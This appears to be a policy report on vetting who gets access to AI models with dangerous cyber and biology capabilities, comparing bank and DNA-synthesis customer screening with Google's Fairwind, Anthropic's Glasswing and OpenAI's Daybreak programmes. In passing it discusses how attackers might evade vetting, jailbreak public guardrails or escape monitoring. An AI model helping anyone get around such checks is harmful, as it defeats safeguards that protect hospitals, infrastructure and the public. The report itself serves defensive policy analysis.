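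Stricter laws over the next decade brought no visible improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, in which 10% of emails led to an offer without any identification, up from 8.7%. The two pools of firms differed, so the small rise means little. The paper also quotes the FATF's president, who complained that most banks and companies "take a basic tick-box approach" and do not focus on the real risks.

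Banks are larger and more closely regulated than these firms. To test them, Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real shell companies for *Banking bad?* (2024) and used them to ask for accounts at all the world's internationally connected banks. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption or terrorist financing, and others looked innocuous. The banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. How much money a company would bring also made little difference, which suggests that greed was not the explanation. The researchers think the banks may simply have been following routines.

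An earlier draft of the study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), cites a survey by the British regulator in which over half the banks had failed to make the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some explained that the customer was "very nice" or came "from a respectable family".

All of these experiments relied on email, and some firms may have demanded more documents before completing a sale. An AI developer's software can also refuse to open an account until the applicant uploads a document, which avoids the crudest failure. Judging risk is much harder to automate, and banks did it badly even though regulators have fined some of them billions of dollars. A developer that copies the banks' forms can expect to learn its customers' names, but it has little reason to expect its staff to spot dangerous customers.

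### Customer screening in DNA synthesis

Companies that make and ship DNA from genetic sequences customers submit also have to decide whom to trust. Some orders contain "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Legitimate research often needs these sequences, but they could also help someone create a pathogen.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes customer checks that come in stages. When a customer opens an account, the synthesis company verifies their identity and basic legitimacy. When the customer places an order, the company checks the shipping and payment details and screens the sequence. If screening flags the sequence, the company looks further into who the customer is and what they plan to do with the DNA.

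National and international guidance from 2024 and 2025 broadly agrees on this approach, according to Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. Every customer proves their identity, but only those who order sequences of concern must also show that they and their intended use are legitimate. The guidance separates the legitimacy of the customer from that of the use more clearly than Shah and colleagues do when they write of "trustworthiness". The arrangement resembles a permission check, because most customers never face the stricter requirements.

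Legitimacy is harder to define. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a 2024 US framework required individual customers for synthetic DNA to have a legitimate need, no red flags and an affiliation with a legitimate institution. The institution needed legal standing and either a mission in the life sciences or some other relevant use for the DNA. An unaffiliated biologist would therefore fail even with a good reason for the order. Carter and colleagues, who have worked on standard screening forms, report that companies still lack clear answers on how much checking is enough and how to decide once they have the information.

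Few companies do all of this, although the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has committed its members to screening both sequences and customers. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* names cost as a major barrier to wider adoption. It cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for checking the legitimacy of customers who buy longer pieces of DNA. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* summarises a US government consultation in which many respondents said the greatest cost was paying experts to review false alarms. The government then recommended that customers declare sequences of concern themselves and send proof of their legitimacy with the order. AI developers could copy this, since an honest applicant usually knows in advance which restricted ability they need.

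US policy has changed repeatedly. As *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts, the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, later made screening a condition of federal funding, and countermanded that requirement in 2025. The current policy dates from 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) sets out its main terms:

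- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.
- The suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the suppliers by posing as an attacker.
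- Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy does not cover laboratories and individuals without federal money, but bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to them. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would make customer checks a legal duty (Peresson and Stadler, *Closing the implementation gap*, 2026). In June 2026, the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter calling for legal requirements to screen DNA orders (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

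### Where the analogies fail

Banks are legally required to vet customers and risk fines if they fail to. The review in the 2025 paper has no such legal backing. The developer writes the policy, judges the applicants and earns money from those it approves. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer follows its own policy, and the shell company experiments give them reason not to assume that it does.

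Banks and DNA companies also share information that AI developers mostly lack. Governments publish lists of suspected terrorists, and NIST will maintain one list of sequences for all certified suppliers. AI developers can check the terrorist lists too, but few people who might misuse an exploit will be on them. Developers have no common register of people they have turned away, so someone rejected by one can apply to the next. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, address the same problem for DNA. Their goals for 2030 include having more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers, and keeping attackers unsure which of the remaining providers might let an order through.

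Reporting also differs. When a bank notices an anomaly, the law may require it to file a report, which the authorities can combine with others. Under the new US policy, flagged DNA orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. An AI developer can call the police, but the 2025 paper describes no regular channel for doing so. A suspicion too weak to justify refusing an applicant may therefore be recorded only in the developer's own files.

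DNA also takes time to make and goes to a physical address, so the company can review an order before shipping it and ask about the purpose of each order it flags. An AI developer that approves a user agrees in advance to thousands of answers, each of which arrives within seconds. Biology also has universities, biosafety committees and laboratories that can vouch for people, whereas much of security research takes place outside any comparable institution.

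### Four applicants

A hospital security team that wants a working exploit to test its file-transfer server has a strong application. The developer can check the members' passports and find the hospital in public registers. It can also partly verify the purpose by asking the team to place a particular file on the server, which would prove that they control it. The developer could then approve tests of that server only.

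The main risk is that the applicant is not who they claim to be. An extortionist who has already broken into the hospital's network could write from a real staff address and also place the file. Calling the hospital's published phone number would catch many such attempts. After approval, shared logins and departing contractors make it hard to know who is using the account. A cyber policy would also need to accept organisations outside the security industry that have a relevant use for the ability, much as the DNA framework does for organisations outside the life sciences.

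An independent security researcher is much harder to judge. The developer can verify the researcher's name, but no employer can vouch for them. Their stated purpose is to find unknown flaws in other people's software, which attackers also do. They cannot name the flaw in advance and may not have the software maker's permission to look for it. The best evidence is a public record, such as credit from software makers for fixed flaws that the researcher had reported privately. This shows skill and a history of responsible behaviour, but it does not rule out that the researcher sold other flaws to criminals. Relying on it also excludes beginners, who have no record yet.

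A strict rule about affiliation would exclude this applicant, and everyone who uses the software would be somewhat worse off. A developer could instead accept references from software makers and begin with limited access, such as help with analysing flaws but not with writing finished exploits. Newcomers could then build a record. A patient attacker could do the same, but would have to do months of useful work under a verified name.

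Unlike the independent researcher, the virology student has a university email address, which is easy to verify but proves only enrolment. The university is plainly a legitimate institution with a mission in the life sciences, but it has not said that this student needs details of viral surface proteins, and it may not know that the student has asked for them. The useful evidence would come from a supervisor who confirms the project, or from a protocol that a committee has approved.

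For DNA, the laboratory adds a further safeguard, because the supplier can ship to the university, where somebody has to receive the parcel. A model's answer goes straight to the student's laptop, so the developer might give the account to the laboratory, with the supervisor responsible for it and a separate login for each student. The US policy on DNA gives universities a reason to take such supervision seriously, since the whole institution can lose its funding over one member's violation. A student who is merely curious would lose access to the restricted material but still have textbooks and the ordinary model. That loss seems acceptable when the material could contribute to a catastrophe.

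The fourth applicant is a company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses. It legitimately passes every check. A year later, one of its employees, acting alone, uses the model to break into a network for private gain. Everything in the company's application is still true. A list of its owners would not have helped, because the employee is not one of them, and neither would checking the employee's passport, which is genuine.

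Better vetting of the company could not have predicted this. The developer can limit the damage through the terms of approval, which could require a separate named login for each employee and require the company to register each client before testing begins. A request aimed at an unregistered network would then stand out, but if the employee attacks a registered client, the queries will look like ordinary work. The company may be better placed than the developer to notice such an attack, because it knows who is assigned to which job.

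### Whether vetting can tell legitimate users from others

The second premise behind vetted access was that vetting can tell legitimate users from others. How far a review achieves this depends on how much more often honest applicants pass than malicious ones:

odds that an approved user is malicious = odds that an applicant is malicious × (share of malicious applicants who pass ÷ share of honest applicants who pass)

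Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the review passes 90% of honest applicants and 45% of malicious ones. Malicious applicants are then half as likely to pass as honest ones, so about 1 approved user in 2,000 is malicious. If the developer approves 20,000 people, about ten of them will be malicious. An identity check alone may do worse, since malicious people with genuine documents pass about as often as anyone else. The shell company experiments suggest that staff who are supposed to judge risk may not reduce the share of malicious users much either.

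The calculation leaves out people who never apply because they do not want to give their names. Deterring them could be the greatest benefit of vetting, and it does not require judging anyone's character. The deterrent should work best on opportunists who fear arrest, and less well on people who are beyond the reach of the police or have a stolen identity.

The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Vetting can separate people willing to be held to account from anonymous strangers, but it cannot reliably separate good intentions from bad ones. It also tends to reject honest people who lack an institutional affiliation, like the independent researcher, and to accept dishonest people who have one, like the tester acting alone. Ten threat actors among 20,000 approved users may be tolerable if each can do only limited damage with exploits for known flaws before the developer notices.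 Even one could be too many if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, so a developer would have reason to approve far fewer people for that kind of help and to require a supervisor or committee to confirm each project.

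## Google's Fairwind Program and the staged release of Gemini 4

In 2026 Google put vetted access into practice for cybersecurity. It vets organisations and lets each one choose which employees use the restricted models, so Google does not have to judge what an individual intends. That autumn it also gave approved organisations about two weeks' early access to two general-purpose models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon.

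### Who can join

The Fairwind Program had a forerunner in the planned release of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching software flaws, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 21 July 2026. The model was built on one of the company's cheaper general models. Because the technology is dual-use, Google DeepMind planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners, in a limited pilot.

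The Fairwind Program opened on 2 September with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, names the groups that Google admits first:

- governments and national cyber authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance
- core technology platforms, whose software many other organisations depend on

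Partners can use the model in CodeMender, a Google agent that finds and verifies flaws in a program's code, then writes and checks patches. Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, claims that this cuts the time to produce a fix from weeks to minutes.

On launch day, Flynn said the programme had "more than 650" participating partners worldwide. Fewer organisations may have the restricted models, because Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page offers them to "a set of" partners.

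Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. The page directs those that are not yet Cloud customers to instructions for getting started with Google Cloud. Google promises a reply "as soon as we can", but only to applicants who meet its criteria.

### The conditions

Google runs a background check on each organisation that applies, covering its security history and record of ethical operations. Approved organisations may use the models for dual-use tasks only if the purpose is defence or academic research. Google DeepMind's examples of such tasks are authorised threat simulation (imitating an attack with permission), reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and malware analysis.

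The organisation may give access only to its internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses). Employees must log in individually, using phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. This usually means a physical key or a device that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot capture anything useful. The organisation must track which employees have access and how they use it, and may not share, redistribute or sell access.

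These rules would favour the hospital security team from the earlier examples, because healthcare is a priority sector and attacking the hospital's own file-transfer server to see whether a patch works is an authorised simulation. An extortionist who tricked an employee into revealing a password still could not log in. The login rule would help less if the extortionist had taken over the employee's computer, because the employee may already be logged in there.

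A smaller hospital could have trouble qualifying, because it is unclear whether one technician who looks after the printers, the patient records and the firewall counts as a cybersecurity team. The hospital could instead hire a security company that belongs to Fairwind, since the ban on selling access to the model does not explicitly cover selling work done with it.

The independent security researcher has no obvious way to join Fairwind, however good their public record, because they have no organisation for Google to check. The virology student cannot use Fairwind either, because it covers only cybersecurity.

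### Comparison with the 2025 proposals

Fairwind adopts some of the ideas that Shah and colleagues listed in 2025, makes partner organisations responsible for others, and adds a few of its own. The table compares the paper's ideas with the conditions on the programme's page. Google's contracts with partners may contain further conditions.

| Idea in the 2025 paper | Fairwind's published conditions |
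|---|---|
| A policy on which uses justify access | Present: dual-use tasks for defence or academic research |
| A statement of intended use from each applicant | Not mentioned |
| Checks on identity and trustworthiness | Present for organisations; not mentioned for their employees |
| A review of the applicant's past queries | Not mentioned |
| Google trains and tests any customised version itself | Not mentioned |
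| A permission check or a separate model | Present: separate models for approved partners |
| Monitoring after approval | Partner must track its employees' access and use |
| Action against people who let others into their account | Sharing and resale banned; penalty not stated |
| No equivalent | New: phishing-resistant login |
| No equivalent | New: access for security teams only |

The most important gap is the statement of intended use. A list of permitted tasks applies equally to every partner, so Google cannot use it to tell that a particular request is out of place. "Authorised threat simulation" describes the hospital testing its own server, but a dishonest employee attacking someone else's server would claim to be doing the same thing. Google could close this gap by having partners register their targets in advance, as the network-testing company did in the earlier example.

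The new conditions address how to keep unapproved people from using an approved account, a problem the 2025 paper barely discusses. They are ordinary corporate security measures and are easier to enforce than a judgement about character. For example, Google can more easily refuse a login that lacks the right key than confirm that the person holding the key works on the incident response team.

### Vetting organisations instead of people

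An employer usually knows more about its staff than Google could learn from a passport, because it has interviewed them and can see what they are working on. It can also dismiss them, and it has a reason to supervise them, since the whole organisation could lose its access over misuse. Vetting 650 organisations is far less work than vetting everyone they employ.

But a good record says little about each employee. Suppose that all 650 partners give access to 20 people each, and that one person in 10,000 would abuse it. With *n* people and a probability *p* that any one of them would do so, the chance that at least one would is:

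1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9999¹³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 73%

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently, but it shows why a low rate of dishonesty among employees does not rule out misuse. Stricter background checks on the organisations would hardly change the result, because most of the risk would come from individuals inside reputable ones, such as the network tester acting alone in the earlier examples.

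Google relies on the partners' own records to catch insiders who misuse the models. But the employees allowed to use the models are security staff, who in many organisations also run the systems that record what employees do. They may know which activity gets noticed, and may even be able to delete the evidence. A partner can reduce this risk by giving the records to a separate department, but the published conditions do not require it.

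They also do not specify whether partners must pass the records to Google. A company looking for flaws in its own unreleased software has good reasons to keep its queries private, and Google DeepMind promises to protect customers' data. But if Google sees little of what partners do, it cannot notice that employees at three different partners are attacking the same target. Patterns of this kind are one reason the 2025 paper listed other users' conversations among the evidence a monitor could use.

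Google can still punish the partner, but cutting off a whole hospital over one employee would leave patients less protected, and both sides know it. The threat of a cutoff is more credible against a security company that has competitors.

### Argon and Carbon, from vetted defenders to the public

In its first month, Fairwind restricted access only to a specialised cyber model. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced a general-purpose model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that Google would give its internal teams and trusted defenders in Fairwind a version without cyber guardrails, the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous cyber requests. Other users would get access later, starting with paying API users and subscribers to Google AI Ultra,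 an expensive consumer plan.

On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that Argon was open to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Google published its explanation of the safeguards, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the same day.

Google repeated the sequence with Carbon, which it called its strongest model so far. According to KIberblick's German report *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Google announced on 28 October that the model would go first to "a subset of cyber defenders" and then to more Fairwind partners. Developers, businesses and consumers would get it "as soon as possible", with no date given. They got it on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

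| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Fairwind partners | Fairwind's terms |
| 30 September | Argon without cyber guardrails | Selected Fairwind defenders, Google's own teams | Fairwind's terms for the outside defenders |
| 13 October | Argon | Developers, enterprises, scientists, consumers | Safeguards in and around the model |
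| From 28 October | Carbon | Some cyber defenders, then more through Fairwind | Selection by Google |
| 10 November | Carbon | Developers, enterprises, scientists, consumers | No Fairwind approval needed |
| 23 November | Gemini 4 Neon for cyber | Customers with work approved through Fairwind | Place on an approved list, special contract terms |

Moon (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*, describes the first recipients of Carbon as cybersecurity companies. If that is accurate, hospitals and power companies were not among the first to receive it, although Fairwind names them as priorities. One argument for this order is that a security company can protect many clients at once and probably needs less help to use a new model.

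#### What the vetted version adds

Argon's release changed what Fairwind restricts. Zorz describes a test by Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, in which models probed live web systems without seeing the source code. Argon did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping the points an attacker could try, finding flaws and producing evidence that they were real. Google opened Argon to the public less than six weeks after restricting Flash Cyber, the weaker model in this test, on 2 September.

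This is not necessarily a contradiction, because the public version of Argon has cyber guardrails. But Google now releases the ability to find flaws and withholds a version that uses it more freely. Redwood Research had expected that developers could not keep cyber abilities out of their main models.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) show the same arrangement for a third model in the family, Gemini 4 Neon. On 23 November, CodeMender gained support for ordinary Neon, and Google made a separate "Neon for cyber" available to customers on Fairwind's approved list, for defensive work only. The technical name of this version ends in "cyber-permissive".

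A vetted user avoids refusals, and an attacker who jailbreaks the public version avoids some of them too. Fairwind's value as a barrier therefore depends on how well the public guardrails resist jailbreaks. If they resist them well, defenders keep an advantage for as long as they have the less restricted version. The defenders' advantage is mostly the time they had before the public release if attackers can bypass the guardrails easily.

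That time was 13 days for Argon and at most 13 for Carbon. Flynn argues that early access gives defenders a "vital adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers can exploit new capabilities. The window is more useful to the makers of widely used software than to their customers. Two weeks may be enough for a software company to find a serious flaw, fix it and publish an update, but it is often too short for the hospitals that use the software, which have to test the update and find a time to take the system offline.

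An early success with Argon illustrates the difference. Wiz runs a free service called Scan for Good, which looks for dangerous weaknesses in critical public infrastructure and fixes them. Zorz reports that Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide, which exposed sensitive personal information and which earlier frontier models had missed. Hospitals can benefit from this finding without access to Argon, but only once the flaw is patched, and Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it.

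#### What the public version relies on

Before the wide release, Google said it was strengthening its safeguards against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. According to Zorz, internal and external red teams had attacked these safeguards, and Google was still adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers. Monitors also tracked the model's reasoning and actions and could stop it. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release.

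Defenders who use a version without cyber guardrails can show Google what legitimate security work looks like, which should reduce wrongful refusals. But because these defenders work without the guardrails, Google has to learn from its red teams whether the guardrails would stop an attacker.

Google's safety report on Argon evaluates safeguards for both cyber and biology, measuring how much harmful activity they cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. However, its section on trusted access has a subsection for only one programme, Fairwind, through which security teams that meet a refusal can ask for a less restricted model. Biologists with equally good reasons cannot do so through Fairwind. This caution is understandable, since a biological attack might require only a few answers from the model, but it limits legitimate biologists to what the public safeguards allow.

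For members of the public, Google relies on these safeguards, on enforcement against accounts after launch, and to some extent on payment. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* that the November release opened Carbon to "paying developers and businesses", although Google's announcement also included consumers. A paid account gives Google a billing record, which may discourage casual offenders who use their own card. The record does not show the user's employer or purpose.

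The price is not much of a barrier either. Argon launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both rates due to double later. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Google also raised the model's maximum response length from 64,000 tokens to 1 million, so an attacker could buy the longest possible response for about $10 plus the cost of the input. Even a fivefold surcharge, like the one Redwood Research suggested for biology, would not deter a criminal who expected a large ransom.

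The higher limit also affects monitoring. A million-token response can contain many steps of planning and testing, and a person who reviewed only the request would miss most of what happened, so Google's monitors have to follow the work as it proceeds.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic also restricted access to a model with strong cyber abilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI* describes Project Glasswing, an initiative built around Claude Mythos, a frontier model that Anthropic tuned to detect vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. Anthropic released the model to selected technology firms, including Google. Selected Google Cloud customers could also use Mythos Preview through Google's platform.

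Fairwind and Glasswing both restrict access by organisation. Fairwind has a public application route, whereas the account of Glasswing describes only selected firms and customers. Google released Argon to the public within two weeks and withheld the version without cyber guardrails. Glasswing restricted access to the whole Mythos model, which is a stronger barrier because outsiders have no public version to jailbreak. The restriction also excludes people with harmless uses, as early access to GPT-3 did.

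Anthropic has a less exclusive scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for some of its other models. It lets verified organisations use Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 for legitimate cybersecurity work. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list it as a preview feature. OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, verifies individuals as well as organisations.

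Google controls admission to Fairwind, but its own access to Mythos through Glasswing depends on a competitor. A large technology company can hope to be admitted to several such programmes because it runs important software and has a professional security team. Small hospitals and independent researchers are likely to be left out of all of them because they do not fit that description. Having several companies decide whom to admit will therefore not necessarily spread access more widely than having one decide.

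### Who gets protected first

The objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies applies here. By choosing who receives a cyber model first, Google influences whose systems are repaired first. An organisation left out may face attackers with comparable tools before it can prepare, and neither its customers nor the public has a vote in Google's decision.

Google also has a commercial interest in which organisations get access. Organisations apply through the staff who handle their Cloud accounts, and those without an account are directed to get one. A hospital that uses another company's cloud therefore faces an extra step, though it is just as important to its patients. This does not show that Google favours its best customers, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out because the programme's page gives broad criteria, no scoring system and no way to appeal.

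Flynn says Google starts with the organisations "most critical to society's resilience". Repairing a widely used platform can protect millions of people who never hear of Fairwind. Governments and hospitals are reasonable choices by almost anyone's standard. Admitting everyone at once would also admit attackers, and defenders would lose their head start. Flynn says Google will expand access over time and work with industry, governments and leaders of the open-weight community to balance openness with security.

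Google also helps organisations outside the programme. Any Cloud customer can use CodeMender with the publicly available models. Google.org, the company's charitable arm, has put $36 million into 35 cyber clinics, which have given free, hands-on support to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities in the United States. The clinics have helped nearly twice as many organisations as Fairwind had partners worldwide at launch, and the funding works out at under $29,000 per organisation. A hospital with no security team may benefit more from a visit by people who can install the patches than from access to a model.

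These are good reasons to have an order of priority, and Google's is sensible in outline, but they are weaker reasons for Google to apply it alone. A public body could set the criteria and hear appeals while Google continued to run the checks, much as Toh and Jain propose. It would need to decide appeals quickly, because the head start is 13 days and an organisation that waited two weeks would get its answer after the public release.

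## Vetting at the scale of a consumer product

Fairwind opened with about 650 partners. The Gemini app, Google's consumer chatbot, had more than 1 billion monthly users by 11 August 2026, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), up from 750 million at the start of the year. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai put the latest figure at 1 billion on 28 October.

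Google could not vet a billion people the way it vets a hospital that applies to Fairwind. But nearly all of them want help with letters, homework or recipes, and will never ask for a working exploit. The workload therefore depends on whether Google would vet every user, only those who ask for a restricted ability, or the employers and universities that can vouch for them.

### Estimating the workload

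The estimates below use these assumptions, most of them guesses:

- An automated identity check costs $2, the upper end of Wybitul's estimate.
- One check in 20 fails or gives an unclear result, and a person spends 10 minutes sorting it out.
- One user in 1,000 asks for a restricted ability, which makes 1 million applicants.
- Reviewing an applicant's purpose takes 30 minutes.
- Reviewing an organisation takes four hours, and each organisation then gives access to 20 people, whom it checks itself.
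- A reviewer works 1,600 hours a year and costs $60 an hour.

The number of reviewers needed to finish in a year is then:

reviewers = cases × minutes per case ÷ 60 ÷ 1,600

| Approach | Automated checks | Hours of human review | Reviewers for one year | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, identity only | 1 billion | 8.3 million | 5,200 | $2.5 billion |
| Everyone, identity and purpose | 1 billion | 508 million | 318,000 | $32.5 billion |
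| Applicants only, identity and purpose | 1 million | 508,000 | 318 | $32.5 million |
| 50,000 employers and universities | None by Google | 200,000 | 125 | $12 million |

Google could afford to check everyone's identity, which would cost about 6% of the $40.58 billion in operating income that Xinhua reports for its parent company, Alphabet, in the third quarter of 2026. But the checks would bring little benefit, because few of these users would ever need approval. Reviewing everyone's purpose is not feasible.

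Vetting only applicants is feasible even if far more than the guessed 1 million people apply. ISC2, a professional body for the security industry, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide. If all of them applied, Google would need about 1,750 reviewers for a year. A badly tuned classifier is a bigger risk. If it wrongly sent 1% of Gemini's users to get approval, and they all applied, Google would have 10 million extra applications, mostly from people who had no use for the restricted ability.

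Reviewing applications quickly is harder. Vetted defenders had Argon for 13 days before the public did. Google would need about 7,000 reviewers to review a million applications in that time, which includes about nine working days. It could avoid the rush by approving people well before a release and letting the approval carry over to later models.

Vetting users through their employers takes Google the least work because employers do much of it. Google already has many of the contracts: it reported on its *Q4 earnings call* that Gemini Enterprise, its product for businesses, had more than eight million paid seats four months after launch. A paid seat shows that an employer pays for someone's account, but not that the person works in security. Universities' shared login systems offer a similar starting point. An outside service can use them to confirm that someone is a student or staff member,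 but not to find out what that person is working on.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

The closest working example of vetting people who request access is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which the company now calls Daybreak. The program began in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted to replace manual decisions with objective, increasingly automated checks.

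#### How individuals get in

OpenAI's help page describes the process for individuals, who must be at least 18 and have a paid plan:

1. The applicant registers at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key. The account then stops accepting passwords and codes sent by email or text message.
2. The applicant verifies their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government identity document, KYC checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, for this step.
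3. The applicant chooses which security key to use for Daybreak.
4. OpenAI decides. Completing the earlier steps does not guarantee approval.

Neither the identity check nor the key shows what the person wants to do, so OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last criterion is hard to reconcile with the objective checks OpenAI wanted in April, because it takes judgement to apply and favours people who already have a reputation.

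#### What each tier unlocks

Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models for defensive work such as analysing malware or checking patches. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models for authorised penetration testing and exploit development.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often users in each access tier get answers to advanced requests, such as linking several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0% of them. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without any approval.

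This matters a great deal to independent security researchers, because individuals can apply only for Blue. For advanced work, a researcher would submit an identity document and buy a security key to gain half a percentage point on this test. Blue is probably more useful for everyday defence, which the test did not cover. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, and Blue removes OpenAI's filters around GPT-5.6 Sol. But Blue does not reduce refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

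Access for individuals seems to have narrowed during 2026. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By November, according to OpenAI's help page, individuals could not apply for Red, although a few had it as an exception.

#### How organisations get in

An organisation that applies to OpenAI for access may have to describe its security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the workspace it will use. If OpenAI approves the organisation, its administrators switch on access for particular employees or internal projects. Google also lets employers choose which individuals get access.

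OpenAI first offered the strongest model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). An organisation in Red needs separate approval to use it, and its software can call the model only from internet addresses on an approved list.

At the other extreme, OpenAI promised in September 2026, under an agreement with the US government, to approve every verified government entity for Blue, from federal agencies to tribal governments. It then has to verify only that an applicant is a government body. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on every such body to supervise its staff.

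OpenAI tells organisations that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards. It also warned in April that when customers reach its models through another company's platform, it may have less information about who the user is and what the request is for.

#### How many have joined

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026) put the membership at thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI did not separate individuals from teams or say how many applicants it had turned away, so these figures do not show how selective the vetting is.

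If each organisation took four hours to vet, five reviewers could have handled all 2,000 in a year. Daybreak is therefore good evidence that a developer can run vetted access for thousands of people, but weak evidence about whether it could do so for millions. OpenAI may have automated much of the work by now, but it still describes Daybreak access as limited.

OpenAI also reaches organisations it does not vet. Ordinary members may not resell access or build it into products for customers, but approved partners may use the models on a customer's behalf. Pipeline names Cisco, Sophos, EY and PwC among the partners, and explains that access to the models stays with the partners. OpenAI then supervises one partner instead of hundreds of hospitals, but it depends on that partner to confirm that each customer owns the systems it wants tested.

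### Identity checks that already reach millions

OpenAI also runs an identity check for organisations that want API access to its most advanced models. Biometric Update reports that each identity document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, and that some organisations may not qualify. OpenAI explained that "a small minority of developers" intentionally break its usage policies. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected developers to need a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that they belong to the organisation.

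The 90-day limit slows down anyone trying to open many accounts under one name. A person with one genuine passport could still verify about four organisations a year, and would need accomplices or false documents to verify more.

Google has more experience with identity checks on this scale than any AI developer currently needs. Under an advertiser verification programme that began in 2020, Google asks advertisers for documents that prove their legal name and location, and shows the name to people who see the ads. It still suspended more than 39 million advertiser accounts in 2024, most of them before they had shown an ad. Verification identified the remaining advertisers, but Google still had to check whether their ads were honest.

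In August 2025 Google announced a similar rule for Android. Starting in September 2026, certified Android devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would block apps whose developers had not verified their identity, even apps from outside Google's store. Google compared this to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. After hobbyists objected, Google promised a simpler account for students and amateurs, and a way for experienced users to install unverified apps.

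Google's age checks are the best model for a product with a billion users, because adults have to prove their age only if the software flags them as minors. In 2025 Google began to estimate the ages of users in the United States from signals such as their searches and the videos they watch. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can correct the estimate with an identity document or a selfie.

A developer could copy this arrangement for dangerous abilities, as the permission check in the 2025 paper would. But no document can settle a dispute about someone's intentions the way one can settle a dispute about their age.

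| Scheme | What it verifies | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak for individuals | Legal identity, control of a security key | Whether future work will match the stated use |
| OpenAI's check for its programming interface | A person who answers for an organisation | What the organisation's software will do |
| Google's advertiser verification | Legal name and location | Whether the ads are honest |
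| Android developer verification | Who is behind an app | Whether the app is safe |
| Google's age checks | Whether someone is probably an adult | Everything else about them |

### What identity checks cost users

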